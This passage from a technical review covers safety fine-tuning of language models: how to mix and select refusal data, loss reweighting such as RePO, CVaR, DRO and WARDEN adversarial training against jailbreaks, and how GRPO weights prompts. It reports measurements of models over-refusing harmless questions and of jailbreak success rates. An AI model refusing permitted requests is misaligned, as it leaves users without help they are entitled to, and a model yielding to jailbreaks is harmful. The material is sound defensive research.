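| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

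A random 1% of BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's ASR, while the same amount of Aegis data cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BeaverTails contains noisy examples, probably including harmful answers. The third row supports this, because most of the increase disappeared when the selection included only harmful requests paired with refusals. Selecting the longest responses made the model less safe, even with Aegis. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak refusal signals in long responses, but long responses to harmful requests may also be more likely to comply.

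DataRx favors examples where the dataset's response is a clear refusal and the model's own response isn't. It starts with 100 example refusals and 100 harmful answers, and averages the model's activations for each group at every layer. A response's refusal score measures how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful one. For each prompt, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's response from the score of the dataset's response, and it keeps the examples with the largest differences.

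In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and varied the share of safety data. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data lowered the ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the selected examples covered too few risks, so the models overfitted to those instead of learning a broader boundary. This explanation is plausible but untested. A larger sample could also have included more bad examples. Where safety did improve, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose.

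### Are the responses more important than the ratio?

These results are a serious argument against tuning ratios at all. Random and longest-response selection from Aegis used the same share of safety data, yet Llama's ASR was 7.5% with one and 53.7% with the other. If the choice of examples matters that much, a developer might do better to improve the responses than to search for the best mix.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Kim and Kim divided refusals into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, all from the same dataset but with different parts of the response left in. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

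| Safety examples (share of the training set) | 256 (20%) | 512 (33%) | 1,024 (50%) | 2,048 (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 46% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
| Statement and reasons | 40% | 37% | 36% | 34% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 71% | 67% | 66% |

With statements alone, a larger share of safety data made the model much worse at answering these questions. The share hardly mattered with reasons alone, and the model still complied with at most 6% of plain harmful requests. Response length doesn't explain the gap, because cutting the reasons to one sentence gave 69% with 256 examples.

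A fixed opening seems to be the main problem. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only response with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with the harmless questions fell from 65% to 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. In another test, they added refusal statements only to responses about requests containing a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. A fixed opening lets the model commit to a refusal from the first token, based on little more than a keyword. Reasons that named the requested action worked best, with 75% compliance compared with 63% for generic reasons.

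Reasoning before the refusal can help too. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) always used 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful ones. When they put a short reflection written by GPT-4 before each refusal, Llama-2-70B's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 64% to 96%, while its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at or below 1%.

The ratio still matters even with better responses, and Llama was the clearest case of this in Kim and Kim's experiments. As the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples, compliance after reasons-only training fell by 10 points for Mistral, 9 for Gemma and 15 for Qwen, compared with 12, 15 and 23 points after statement-only training. The judge counted any answer containing a disclaimer as a refusal, which may have exaggerated the advantage of reasons over statements.

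The choice of prompts matters even when the responses are identical. Zhang and colleagues paired harmful prompts from Aegis with a single refusal sentence and found that training on prompts the model had failed on lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than training on prompts it already refused. In the TARS experiments, training on borderline prompts reduced refusals even though the model reasoned before answering.

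### What a ratio can and cannot fix

Changing the ratio works well for a model that can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones but refuses too often or too rarely. It can also keep a model from learning to refuse everything, and even a modest share of harmless prompts helps a great deal with this.

Changing the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts can't make up for missing or faulty examples. If no harmless prompt in the training set contains an alarming word, adding more prompts like these will only very slowly correct the model's tendency to refuse prompts that contain such words. If some of the safety data shows the model complying with harmful requests, increasing the share of safety data makes the model less safe. If every refusal starts with the same sentence, more general data may offset the resulting over-refusal but won't remove its cause.

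A developer should therefore check the responses and add borderline prompts before comparing ratios. For each ratio, the developer should measure both ASR and over-refusal on a few hundred prompts each. The developer will need to repeat the comparison for models of other sizes, since Llama 3's best mix differed between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

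## How can the loss give more weight to prompts the model fails on?

A developer who chooses prompts and ratios fixes the weights before training starts. The loss can instead set the weights during training, so that the prompts with the worst results count most at each step. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so very good results on most prompts can offset dangerous results on a few.

### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

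Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. Their example uses a cost model, which gives safe responses a cost of zero or less and unsafe ones a positive cost. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a rule that the average cost must not exceed zero, even though one of the two responses is unsafe.

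Safe RLHF, a widely used method, maximises a reward for helpfulness while requiring the average cost of responses to stay below a limit. Peng and colleagues applied such a rule to a model whose average cost was already below zero, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training made the model no safer because it already satisfied the rule.

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the example, −10 becomes 0 and +5 stays the same, so the average is 2.5. It can only reach zero if every response is safe. RePO maximises

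$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where R is the helpfulness reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and this term keeps the model close to the reference model. The penalty factor λ grows for as long as unsafe responses keep appearing, up to a cap. Safe responses affect training only through their helpfulness.

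| | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca 7B**, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The two Alpaca models have similar average costs, but RePO's gives unsafe responses less than half as often (3.9% compared with 9.4%). We would expect this if compensation was the problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because another team trained and released the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so its lower figures don't show how much the two judges disagree.

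In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately constrain the average cost. They argue that enforcing the constraint on every response would make training brittle, because the largest violation would dominate. RePO partly avoids this by averaging the violations, which limits the influence of a single response in a large batch. But it makes the cost model's errors more harmful. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Safe RLHF's cost model labels a reply unsafe even though the reply refuses to help steal government data and calls the idea dangerous and unethical. Low costs on other responses could offset this false alarm if the constraint applied to the average, but they can't under RePO. RePO's costs came from a model released by the Safe RLHF project.

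### Averaging only the worst results

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of results. For four prompts with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the ordinary average is 0.7. The CVaR is 1.25 when α is 50% and 2.0 when α is 25%. It can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

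The best value of η is the threshold where the worst share begins. Prompts above it get a weight of 1/α and the rest get none. RePO also sets everything on the good side of a threshold to zero, but in this formula the threshold moves as the model changes.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR in reinforcement learning with GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models. The models had to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments politely. The basic CVaR update lowers the probability of each response in the worst share, by an amount that depends on how far its reward falls below the threshold. It doesn't directly reinforce good responses, so the model must already be able to produce some. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started with models fine-tuned on positive text. They also trained on whole batches at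 first, then gradually narrowed them to the worst responses.

The CVaR models did better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, especially on the most negative prompts. For a prompt that called a television film horrendous and boring, the ordinary model's continuation had a sentiment score of −2.84 and the CVaR model's had +0.29. This is only indirect evidence about safety training, because continuing a hostile text politely is different from refusing a harmful request.

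*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst share of the responses to each prompt separately. Every prompt then keeps the same weight, but only its worst responses count. Suppose a model responds harmfully to prompt A half the time and to prompt B one time in a hundred, and all harmful responses are equally bad. If α is 1%, both prompts have the same CVaR, and reducing A's harmful rate from 50% to 2% wouldn't change it. With a larger α, the CVaR would reflect that improvement but give less weight to rare failures. Liu and colleagues argue that no single α suits every use, and train one model that takes α as an input. Feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

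CVaR also depends on failures appearing in the samples. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 512 responses contains a harmful one only about 5% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes sampling low-reward responses more often, so that the model trains on more of the rare failures.

### From the worst case to exponential weights

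Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model on the reweighting of the data that gives the highest loss, within a set distance of the original distribution. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) explains that CVaR is a special case in which no weight may exceed 1/α. If the limit is on the KL divergence instead, the weights vary smoothly with the loss and no prompt's weight drops to zero.

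Suppose a batch contains n prompts with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_n. Ordinary training gives each prompt a share of 1/n. DRO imagines an opponent who chooses new shares q₁ to q_n to make the weighted loss as large as possible:

$$\max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \varepsilon, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The first constraint limits the KL divergence of the prompt weights from equal weights to a radius ε. Without it, the opponent would put all the weight on the prompt with the highest loss.

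The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraints into penalties, with a factor τ for the divergence and μ for the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each share is zero:

$$\ell_i - \tau\big[\log(n q_i) + 1\big] - \mu = 0$$

Solving for q_i gives a constant times exp(ℓ_i/τ). Since the shares must add up to one,

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

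With these shares, the weighted loss minus τ times the divergence equals τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ_i/τ). The opponent's whole problem therefore reduces to a single number, τ, and training minimises

$$\min_\theta\, \min_{\tau > 0}\; \Big\{\tau\varepsilon + \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(\ell_i/\tau)\Big)\Big\}$$

The second term is a log-sum-exp. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is the sum of q_i∇ℓ_i, so a training step on this loss weights each prompt's gradient by its worst-case share, q_i. Multiplying q_i by n gives the prompt's weight on a scale where the average weight is one.

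The table applies this to the four losses from before.

| τ | Share of loss 0.1 | Share of loss 0.2 | Share of loss 0.5 | Share of loss 2.0 | KL divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 22% | 22% | 24% | 32% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 15% | 65% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 91% | 0.99 |

A smaller τ concentrates training on the prompt with the highest loss. The weights depend only on the differences between losses, so how small τ needs to be depends on the size of those differences. If the losses were ten times as large, τ = 5 would give the same weights as τ = 0.5 does in the table.

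The developer can set the radius ε and calculate τ from it. The derivative of the objective with respect to τ is ε minus the KL divergence, so the best τ normally makes the divergence equal to ε. For these four losses, a radius of 0.1 gives a τ of about 1.9 and puts 45% of the weight on the worst prompt.

### WARDEN

In May 2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* applied this form of DRO to safety training under the name WARDEN. WARDEN builds on methods such as Hu and colleagues' DAT, which attack a model by altering the embeddings of its training prompts. It keeps these attacks and replaces only the equal average over their losses. It also adds a fixed penalty κ on the divergence, so that τ = λ + κ, where λ is the multiplier for the radius. Because κ is positive, τ never reaches zero, where the formula breaks down.

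The researchers either learned λ by gradient descent along with the model or solved for the best value at every step. They tested WARDEN with three base methods. CAT also trains on harmless data, CAPO uses a preference loss with no harmless data, and MixAT combines embedding changes with rewritten prompts. The four attacks were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, jailbreaks from the automated method AutoDAN, and machine-optimised strings. The table gives the average ASR over these attacks and the share of 40 simple harmless queries that each model answered.

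| | ASR: equal weights | ASR: learned τ | ASR: solved τ | Harmless queries answered: equal / learned / solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr 7B**, CAT | 7.50% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% / 100% / 97.5% |
| CAPO | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% / 55% / 47.5% |
| MixAT | 1.25% | 0% | – | 97.5% / 100% / – |
| **Mistral 7B**, CAT | 10.00% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% / 95% / 95% |
| CAPO | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% / 95% / 95% |
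| **Llama 2 7B**, CAT | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.50% | 97.5% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 85% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| **Llama 3 8B**, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.50% | 100% / 65% / 100% |
| MixAT | 3.13% | 1.25% | – | 90% / 100% / – |

The ASR fell in nearly every row, and the largest drop was for CAPO on Mistral, where the base method had left the most failures. However, CAPO with WARDEN refused about half of the harmless queries on Zephyr. Llama 3 reached an ASR of zero with CAT but answered only 65% of the harmless queries. These queries were simple, and borderline prompts would probably have led to more refusals.

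WARDEN reweights only the harmful prompts. CAT's harmless data enters the loss separately, with equal weights. CAPO has no harmless data to protect against over-refusal. A developer could include borderline prompts in the worst-case weighting, so that the ones the model wrongly refuses would also gain weight. The experiments didn't include this.

### What a test of 40 behaviours can resolve

The attacks targeted 40 behaviours from HarmBench. For three of the four attack types, a single success changes the ASR by 2.5 points. Even if none of 40 attempts succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The improvement from 6.25% to 4.50% on Llama 3 comes from one fewer success with plain requests and two fewer with optimised strings, partly offset by one extra success with a human jailbreak.

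The drop on Mistral is much clearer. Plain requests succeeded for 13 behaviours, down from 27, and optimised strings succeeded for 11, down from 22. Random variation among test prompts is unlikely to explain either change. But the number for AutoDAN fell only from 10 to 6, which could easily be chance.

Training also varies from run to run. The researchers retrained CAT on Llama 3, and the resulting model had an ASR of 6.25% and answered every harmless query. The version CAT's developers released had an ASR of 1.25% and answered 85% of harmless queries. On Zephyr, the released CAT model had an ASR of 5%, lower than WARDEN's 6.25% with a solved τ.

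Another experiment on Mistral with CAPO also suggests that results vary widely between runs. With λ fixed at 5, the ASR was 53.6%. Solving for λ soon gave smaller values, so fixing it at 5 probably kept the weights fairly close to equal. If so, the ASR should have been near the base method's 44.12%. Learning λ from a starting value of 5 gave an ASR of 36.9%. Under the paper's update rule, λ could fall by at most 0.0001 per step (a learning rate of 0.001 times a radius of 0.1), so it would need at least 10,000 steps to fall by one. These three runs therefore differ by up to 17 points despite apparently similar weights. Solving for λ gave an ASR of 20.63%, well below all three, so concentrating on hard prompts probably helped, but repeated runs would give a better idea of how much.

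The attack success rate was lowest with a radius of about 0.1. Larger values, which concentrate the weight more, made the model less safe. The researchers suggest that a few high-loss examples then dominated training.

### Outliers and wrong labels get the most weight

Like other ways of weighting by loss, DRO emphasises examples with wrong labels. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 5,049 records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. CVaR and another form of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that ordinary models fitted worst, both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training was barely affected, but DRO performed much worse.

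One proposed method drops a small share of the highest losses in each batch before applying DRO to the rest. This protects against bad examples, but it also discards the model's worst real failures. If the four prompts in the earlier example formed a batch and the developer dropped the top quarter, the prompt with a loss of 2.0 would have no influence. The method suits safety training only if the developer can set the dropped share close to the true share of bad examples.

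*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each loss by a trust factor before applying the exponential. If an example has a loss of 2.0 and τ is 0.5, its exponential term is e⁴, or about 55, but a trust factor of 0.2 reduces it to e^0.8, or about 2.2. With standard DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the method raised a Llama model's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4%. It raised a Mistral model's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4%, which is within the margin of error.

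The trust factor comes from classifiers trained to recognise the dataset's "chosen" responses. It can detect an unusual bad response, but not a systematic labelling problem like the one Kumar and colleagues found in this dataset.

Weighting groups of prompts instead of individual ones also limits the damage from wrong labels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trains against the group with the highest average loss. In safety training, each group could be a topic or a kind of attack. Suppose 2% of a group's examples have wrong labels and a loss of 4, while the rest have a loss of 0.1. The group's average loss is only 0.18, so the errors hardly affect its weight. With individual weights and τ = 1, each wrong example would count 49 times as much as a correct one. But the developer has to define the groups in advance, and a rare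 failure within a large group can go unnoticed.

### Do the weights still matter at the end of training?

If a model fits every training example perfectly, its average loss is zero under any weights, so the weights don't favor one such model over another. This is the theoretical reason why the effect of weighting faded in the experiments that *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* reported. Networks trained with weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1 ended up making much the same predictions. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, though, so selecting prompts may work for longer than weighting them.

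*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, including those of DRO. In the paper's simplest case, a linear model with more parameters than examples, every update is a combination of the training examples. The weights change the path training takes, but only one combination fits all the examples exactly, so training always ends there. Regularization changes this result much only if it is strong enough to visibly worsen the model's fit to the training data.

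Sagawa and colleagues found that stopping training early was a practical solution. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. They grouped the examples by the correct answer and by whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "never".

| BERT | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
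| Long training, ordinary loss | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Long training, group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early, ordinary loss | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Stopped early, group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO made almost no difference after long training but raised the worst group's accuracy by nearly 12 points when training stopped early. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar benefit on two image tasks but didn't help BERT. However, Zhai and colleagues point to broad comparisons in which reweighting methods gave no significant improvement on real applications, even with early stopping.

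The objection is probably weaker for safety training. The theorems cover linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time. In the importance-weighting experiments, BERT took over 100 passes through the data before the effect of extreme weights settled, while developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Adversarial training also generates new perturbations at each step, which makes a perfect fit harder to reach. A developer can check whether the objection applies by looking at the training losses. If they are near zero even on the hardest prompts, the weights no longer have much effect on training.

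### Prompts that are not in the data

Like fixed weights, DRO only affects prompts in the training set. Reweighting within a KL-divergence limit can make a rare attack common but can't add a new one. WARDEN's embedding changes expose the model to variations on each prompt, but according to the paper, this doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

The opponent has more freedom if the limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. A distribution can then be close to the training data even if it contains slightly different examples. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed versions of DPO with both kinds of limit to handle changes in what users prefer. Both versions did better than standard DPO when test preferences differed from training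 preferences, but the paper didn't test resistance to attacks. A Wasserstein limit also covers only examples near the existing ones, so for an unfamiliar kind of attack the developer has to add new prompts, for example by sampling them from a diffusion model as Hu and colleagues did.

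## What weight does reinforcement learning give each prompt without being told to?

Reinforcement learning can weight prompts very unequally even when the developer draws them equally often and leaves the loss unweighted. GRPO scores each rollout against others on the same prompt, so the size of a prompt's update depends on how many of its rollouts were safe. Some researchers say that GRPO overemphasises very easy and very hard prompts, while others say that it neglects them. Both are correct, because each group measures the same update against something different.

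### One group of rollouts

Suppose a judge gives a safe response a reward of 1 and an unsafe one a reward of 0, and let p be the probability that the model's next response to a prompt is safe. GRPO then takes four steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of G rollouts, often 8 or 16, and the judge finds k of them safe.
2. The trainer calculates the average reward, μ = k/G, and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(k(G − k))/G.
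3. Each rollout gets an advantage of (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward.
4. The trainer multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its advantage, averages the results over the group and moves the model's parameters in that direction.

If seven of eight rollouts are safe, μ is 0.875 and σ is 0.33. Each safe rollout has an advantage of 0.38 and the unsafe one has −2.65, so the update pushes the model away from the one failure seven times as hard as it pushes towards each success. If all eight are safe, every reward equals the average and there is no update. (Most implementations also limit the size of each change and may penalise distance from a reference model. The derivation below leaves this out.)

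Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a whole group. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the safe rollouts' log-probabilities and s₋ that of the unsafe ones. The k safe rollouts each have an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and the other G − k have −μ/σ, so the update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,s_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,s_-\right] = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(s_+ - s_-) = \sigma\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

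The last step holds because μ(1 − μ) equals σ² when rewards are 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick call the result the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference s₊ − s₋ is the contrast between safe and unsafe rollouts, and σ scales it in the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by σ in the third step, so its update is σ²(s₊ − s₋).

### Two ways to measure the same update

In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived this weight on the contrast in *DisCO*. Because it is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, they concluded that GRPO gives too little weight to very easy and very hard prompts. But *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to maximising the average of arcsin(√p). The derivative of that function is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p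 = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

The two results fit together once we know how the contrast relates to the gradient of p itself. Write Δ for the expected contrast. The gradient of p is ∇p = p·s₊, because each safe response contributes its probability times the gradient of its log-probability. The average gradient over all responses is zero, because their probabilities always add up to one, so p·s₊ + (1 − p)·s₋ = 0. Solving this for s₋ gives Δ = s₊/(1 − p), and therefore

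$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Without the division by σ, the expected update in a large group is p(1 − p)Δ, which is exactly ∇p. With the division, it is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Delta \;=\; \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Li and colleagues' version is on the left, and the arcsine version is on the right. The table also includes a variant from *DisCO* that removes the weight on the contrast.

| | Weight on Δ | at p = 0.5 / 0.99 | Weight on ∇p | at p = 0.5 / 0.99 | Training maximises the average of |
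|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division by σ | p(1 − p) | 0.25 / 0.01 | 1 | 1 / 1 | p |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.5 / 0.1 | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 / 10.1 | 2 arcsin(√p) |
| Unweighted contrast | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4 / 101 | log(p/(1 − p)) |

When p is near 1, even a large step along the contrast barely changes p. GRPO takes a smaller step there than at p = 0.5, but a larger one than gradient ascent on p would take.

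The weight on ∇p is the more useful measure for a developer comparing prompts, because it shows how much a percentage point of safety on one prompt counts relative to a point on another. If the loss on a prompt is its failure rate, 1 − p, this weight is the w(x) of the weighted objective. Under the arcsine objective, raising p from 90% to 99% counts 2.4 times as much as raising it from 50% to 59%.

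The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change. Li and colleagues write that leaving out the division reduces the imbalance between prompts, but by their own measure the imbalance grows. A prompt with a 50% success rate has 5 times the weight of one with a 99% success rate in GRPO, and 25 times the weight without the division. Leaving out the division also makes the weights smaller in absolute terms, but a larger learning rate offsets that.

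To test their explanation, Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions, with and without the weight on the contrast. Without the weight, the share of questions that the model always got right rose faster and the share it always got wrong fell faster. Their full method did 7% better than GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks, but it also changes other parts of the objective.

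### When failures are rare

The formulas for large groups are misleading when failures are rare, because most groups then contain no failure. The chance that a group is all safe or all unsafe is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The expected contrast doesn't depend on k, so GRPO's exact weight on ∇p for a given group size is the average of σ over all possible groups, divided by p(1 − p).

| Chance of a safe response | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Uniform groups, G = 64 | Weight on ∇p, G = 8 | Weight on ∇p, G = 64 | Weight on ∇p, very large G |
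|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 92% | 53% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 31.6 |

With eight rollouts, a percentage point of safety at p = 99% counts only 1.4 times as much as one at 50%, compared with the five times that the large-group formula predicts. The weight for rare failures can't rise above √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. GRPO therefore emphasizes nearly safe prompts only weakly at the group sizes developers commonly use.

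Bay and Yearick found the same pattern in Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Dividing by σ raises the share of the total update that comes from problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, this share rises from 13.9% to 24.7%, but in a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. They also calculated that 44% of the problems would yield no update with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64.

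Uniform groups are probably at least as common in safety training. Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each adversarial prompt from a safety-trained Llama model. More than half of the prompts drew no harmful response, so most groups of eight on those prompts would be uniform. Among the prompts they kept, the median rate of harmful responses was about 9.4%, and at that rate 45% of groups would be uniform.

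Less safe models have the opposite problem. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that half of the groups of eight responses in its safety training contained only unsafe ones. These groups have no safe response to reinforce, so the proposed remedy includes supplying one as a reference. Similarly, if the model refuses a harmless borderline request in every rollout, all the helpfulness rewards are zero and GRPO does nothing to correct the over-refusal.

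A uniform group on a nearly safe prompt wastes rollouts, but it doesn't necessarily distort the weights. Without the division by σ, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p for every prompt, however rare its failures. At p = 99%, the 8% of groups that contain a failure produce updates large enough to make up for the groups that don't. But the groups with failures arrive irregularly. If such a prompt comes up five times during training, with eight rollouts each time, it has a 67% chance of never producing a failure.

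### Biased advantages and discarded groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare the advantage a rollout gets with the one it would get if p were known exactly. They mainly analyse the version without division, where the correct advantage is R − p. The error averages zero across all groups, but the advantages are biased among mixed groups, which are the only ones that change the model.

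Suppose the true success rate p is 99% and the group has eight rollouts. A mixed group contains at least one failure, so its measured success rate is at most 87.5%. A lone unsafe rollout gets an advantage of −0.875 where the correct value is −0.99, and each safe rollout gets 0.125 where the correct value is 0.01. The failure therefore gets too small a penalty and the successes too much credit. On hard prompts, successes get too little credit. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by σ doesn't remove the bias.

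This is probably a much smaller obstacle to correcting rare failures than the scarcity of mixed groups. The average penalty is about an eighth too small at both p = 50% and p = 99%, so a slightly higher learning rate would offset the shortfall.

Yang and colleagues' correction multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how far the group's success rate is from a running average over recent batches. On prompts easier than this average, it increases the penalty for failures and reduces the reward for successes, which is what a developer would want for rare harmful responses. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO, the correction raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7.

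Another popular variant, DAPO, discards uniform groups and samples more until the batch is full. If the trainer replaces the discarded groups by drawing new prompts, each prompt enters the batch in proportion to its chance of producing a mixed group. Every prompt's expected contribution then grows by the same factor, so the relative weights don't change.

If the trainer instead keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with p = 99% needs 13 groups of eight on average, or about 104 rollouts, and its weight rises thirteenfold. Its average GRPO update is then 71% as large as that of a prompt with p = 50%, up from 6%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, resampling uniform groups took 3.5 times as many rollouts overall. The initially hardest quarter of the problems improved fastest under this scheme. GRPO brought them to a success rate of 99%, compared with 88% without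 the division. However, each simulated problem had its own single adjustable parameter, so progress on one couldn't help or harm another as it can in a language model.

Discarding groups might also let the model forget what it has learned. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tracked mathematics problems that a model had solved in all 16 rollouts. After the next training step, average accuracy on these problems fell to about 95%. They attribute the drop to drift, since groups with uniform rewards provide no gradient to keep the behaviour stable, and they add a penalty for large changes on such problems.

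Much of this drop may come from luck in the earlier perfect score. If all success rates were equally likely to begin with, the expected success rate after 16 successes in 16 attempts would be 17/18, or 94%, even if the model didn't change. A second set of rollouts from the unchanged model would show how much of the drop is drift. Drift is still a safety concern, because a model that has learned to refuse a kind of request gets no further reinforcement for refusing it.

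### Mathematics has better judges

The identity and the weights derived from it follow from algebra, so they hold for any reward of 0 or 1, including a safety judge's. But the evidence that changing the weights helps comes from experiments that did not measure attack success or over-refusal. Li and colleagues and Liao and colleagues tested their methods on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues also tested theirs on programming, instruction following and tool use. Bay and Yearick used only mathematics data and a simulation.

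These results may not carry over to safety training, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost without error, while a safety judge is less reliable. Suppose a model responds unsafely to a prompt once in 1,000 rollouts, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. About 91% of flags are then false. If the only flag in a group of eight is false, a safe response gets an advantage of −2.65, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

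Any method that gives more weight to nearly safe prompts also gives more weight to these mistakes. The unweighted contrast is affected most, because one flag in eight produces as large an update as an even split. With GRPO, one flag in eight produces an update about two-thirds as large as an even split does, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, less than half as large.

### Sampling around a target difficulty

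In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) control the weights in safety training by choosing which prompts GRPO receives. They first fine-tune a reasoning model on 100 examples, then sample four responses to each harmful prompt. A judge scores the responses for identifying the risk, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning and being useful within safe limits. A prompt's difficulty d is one minus the average total reward.

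The method drops the easiest tenth of the prompts, where the model already does well, and samples the rest without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

$$\tilde w(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(d(x)-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

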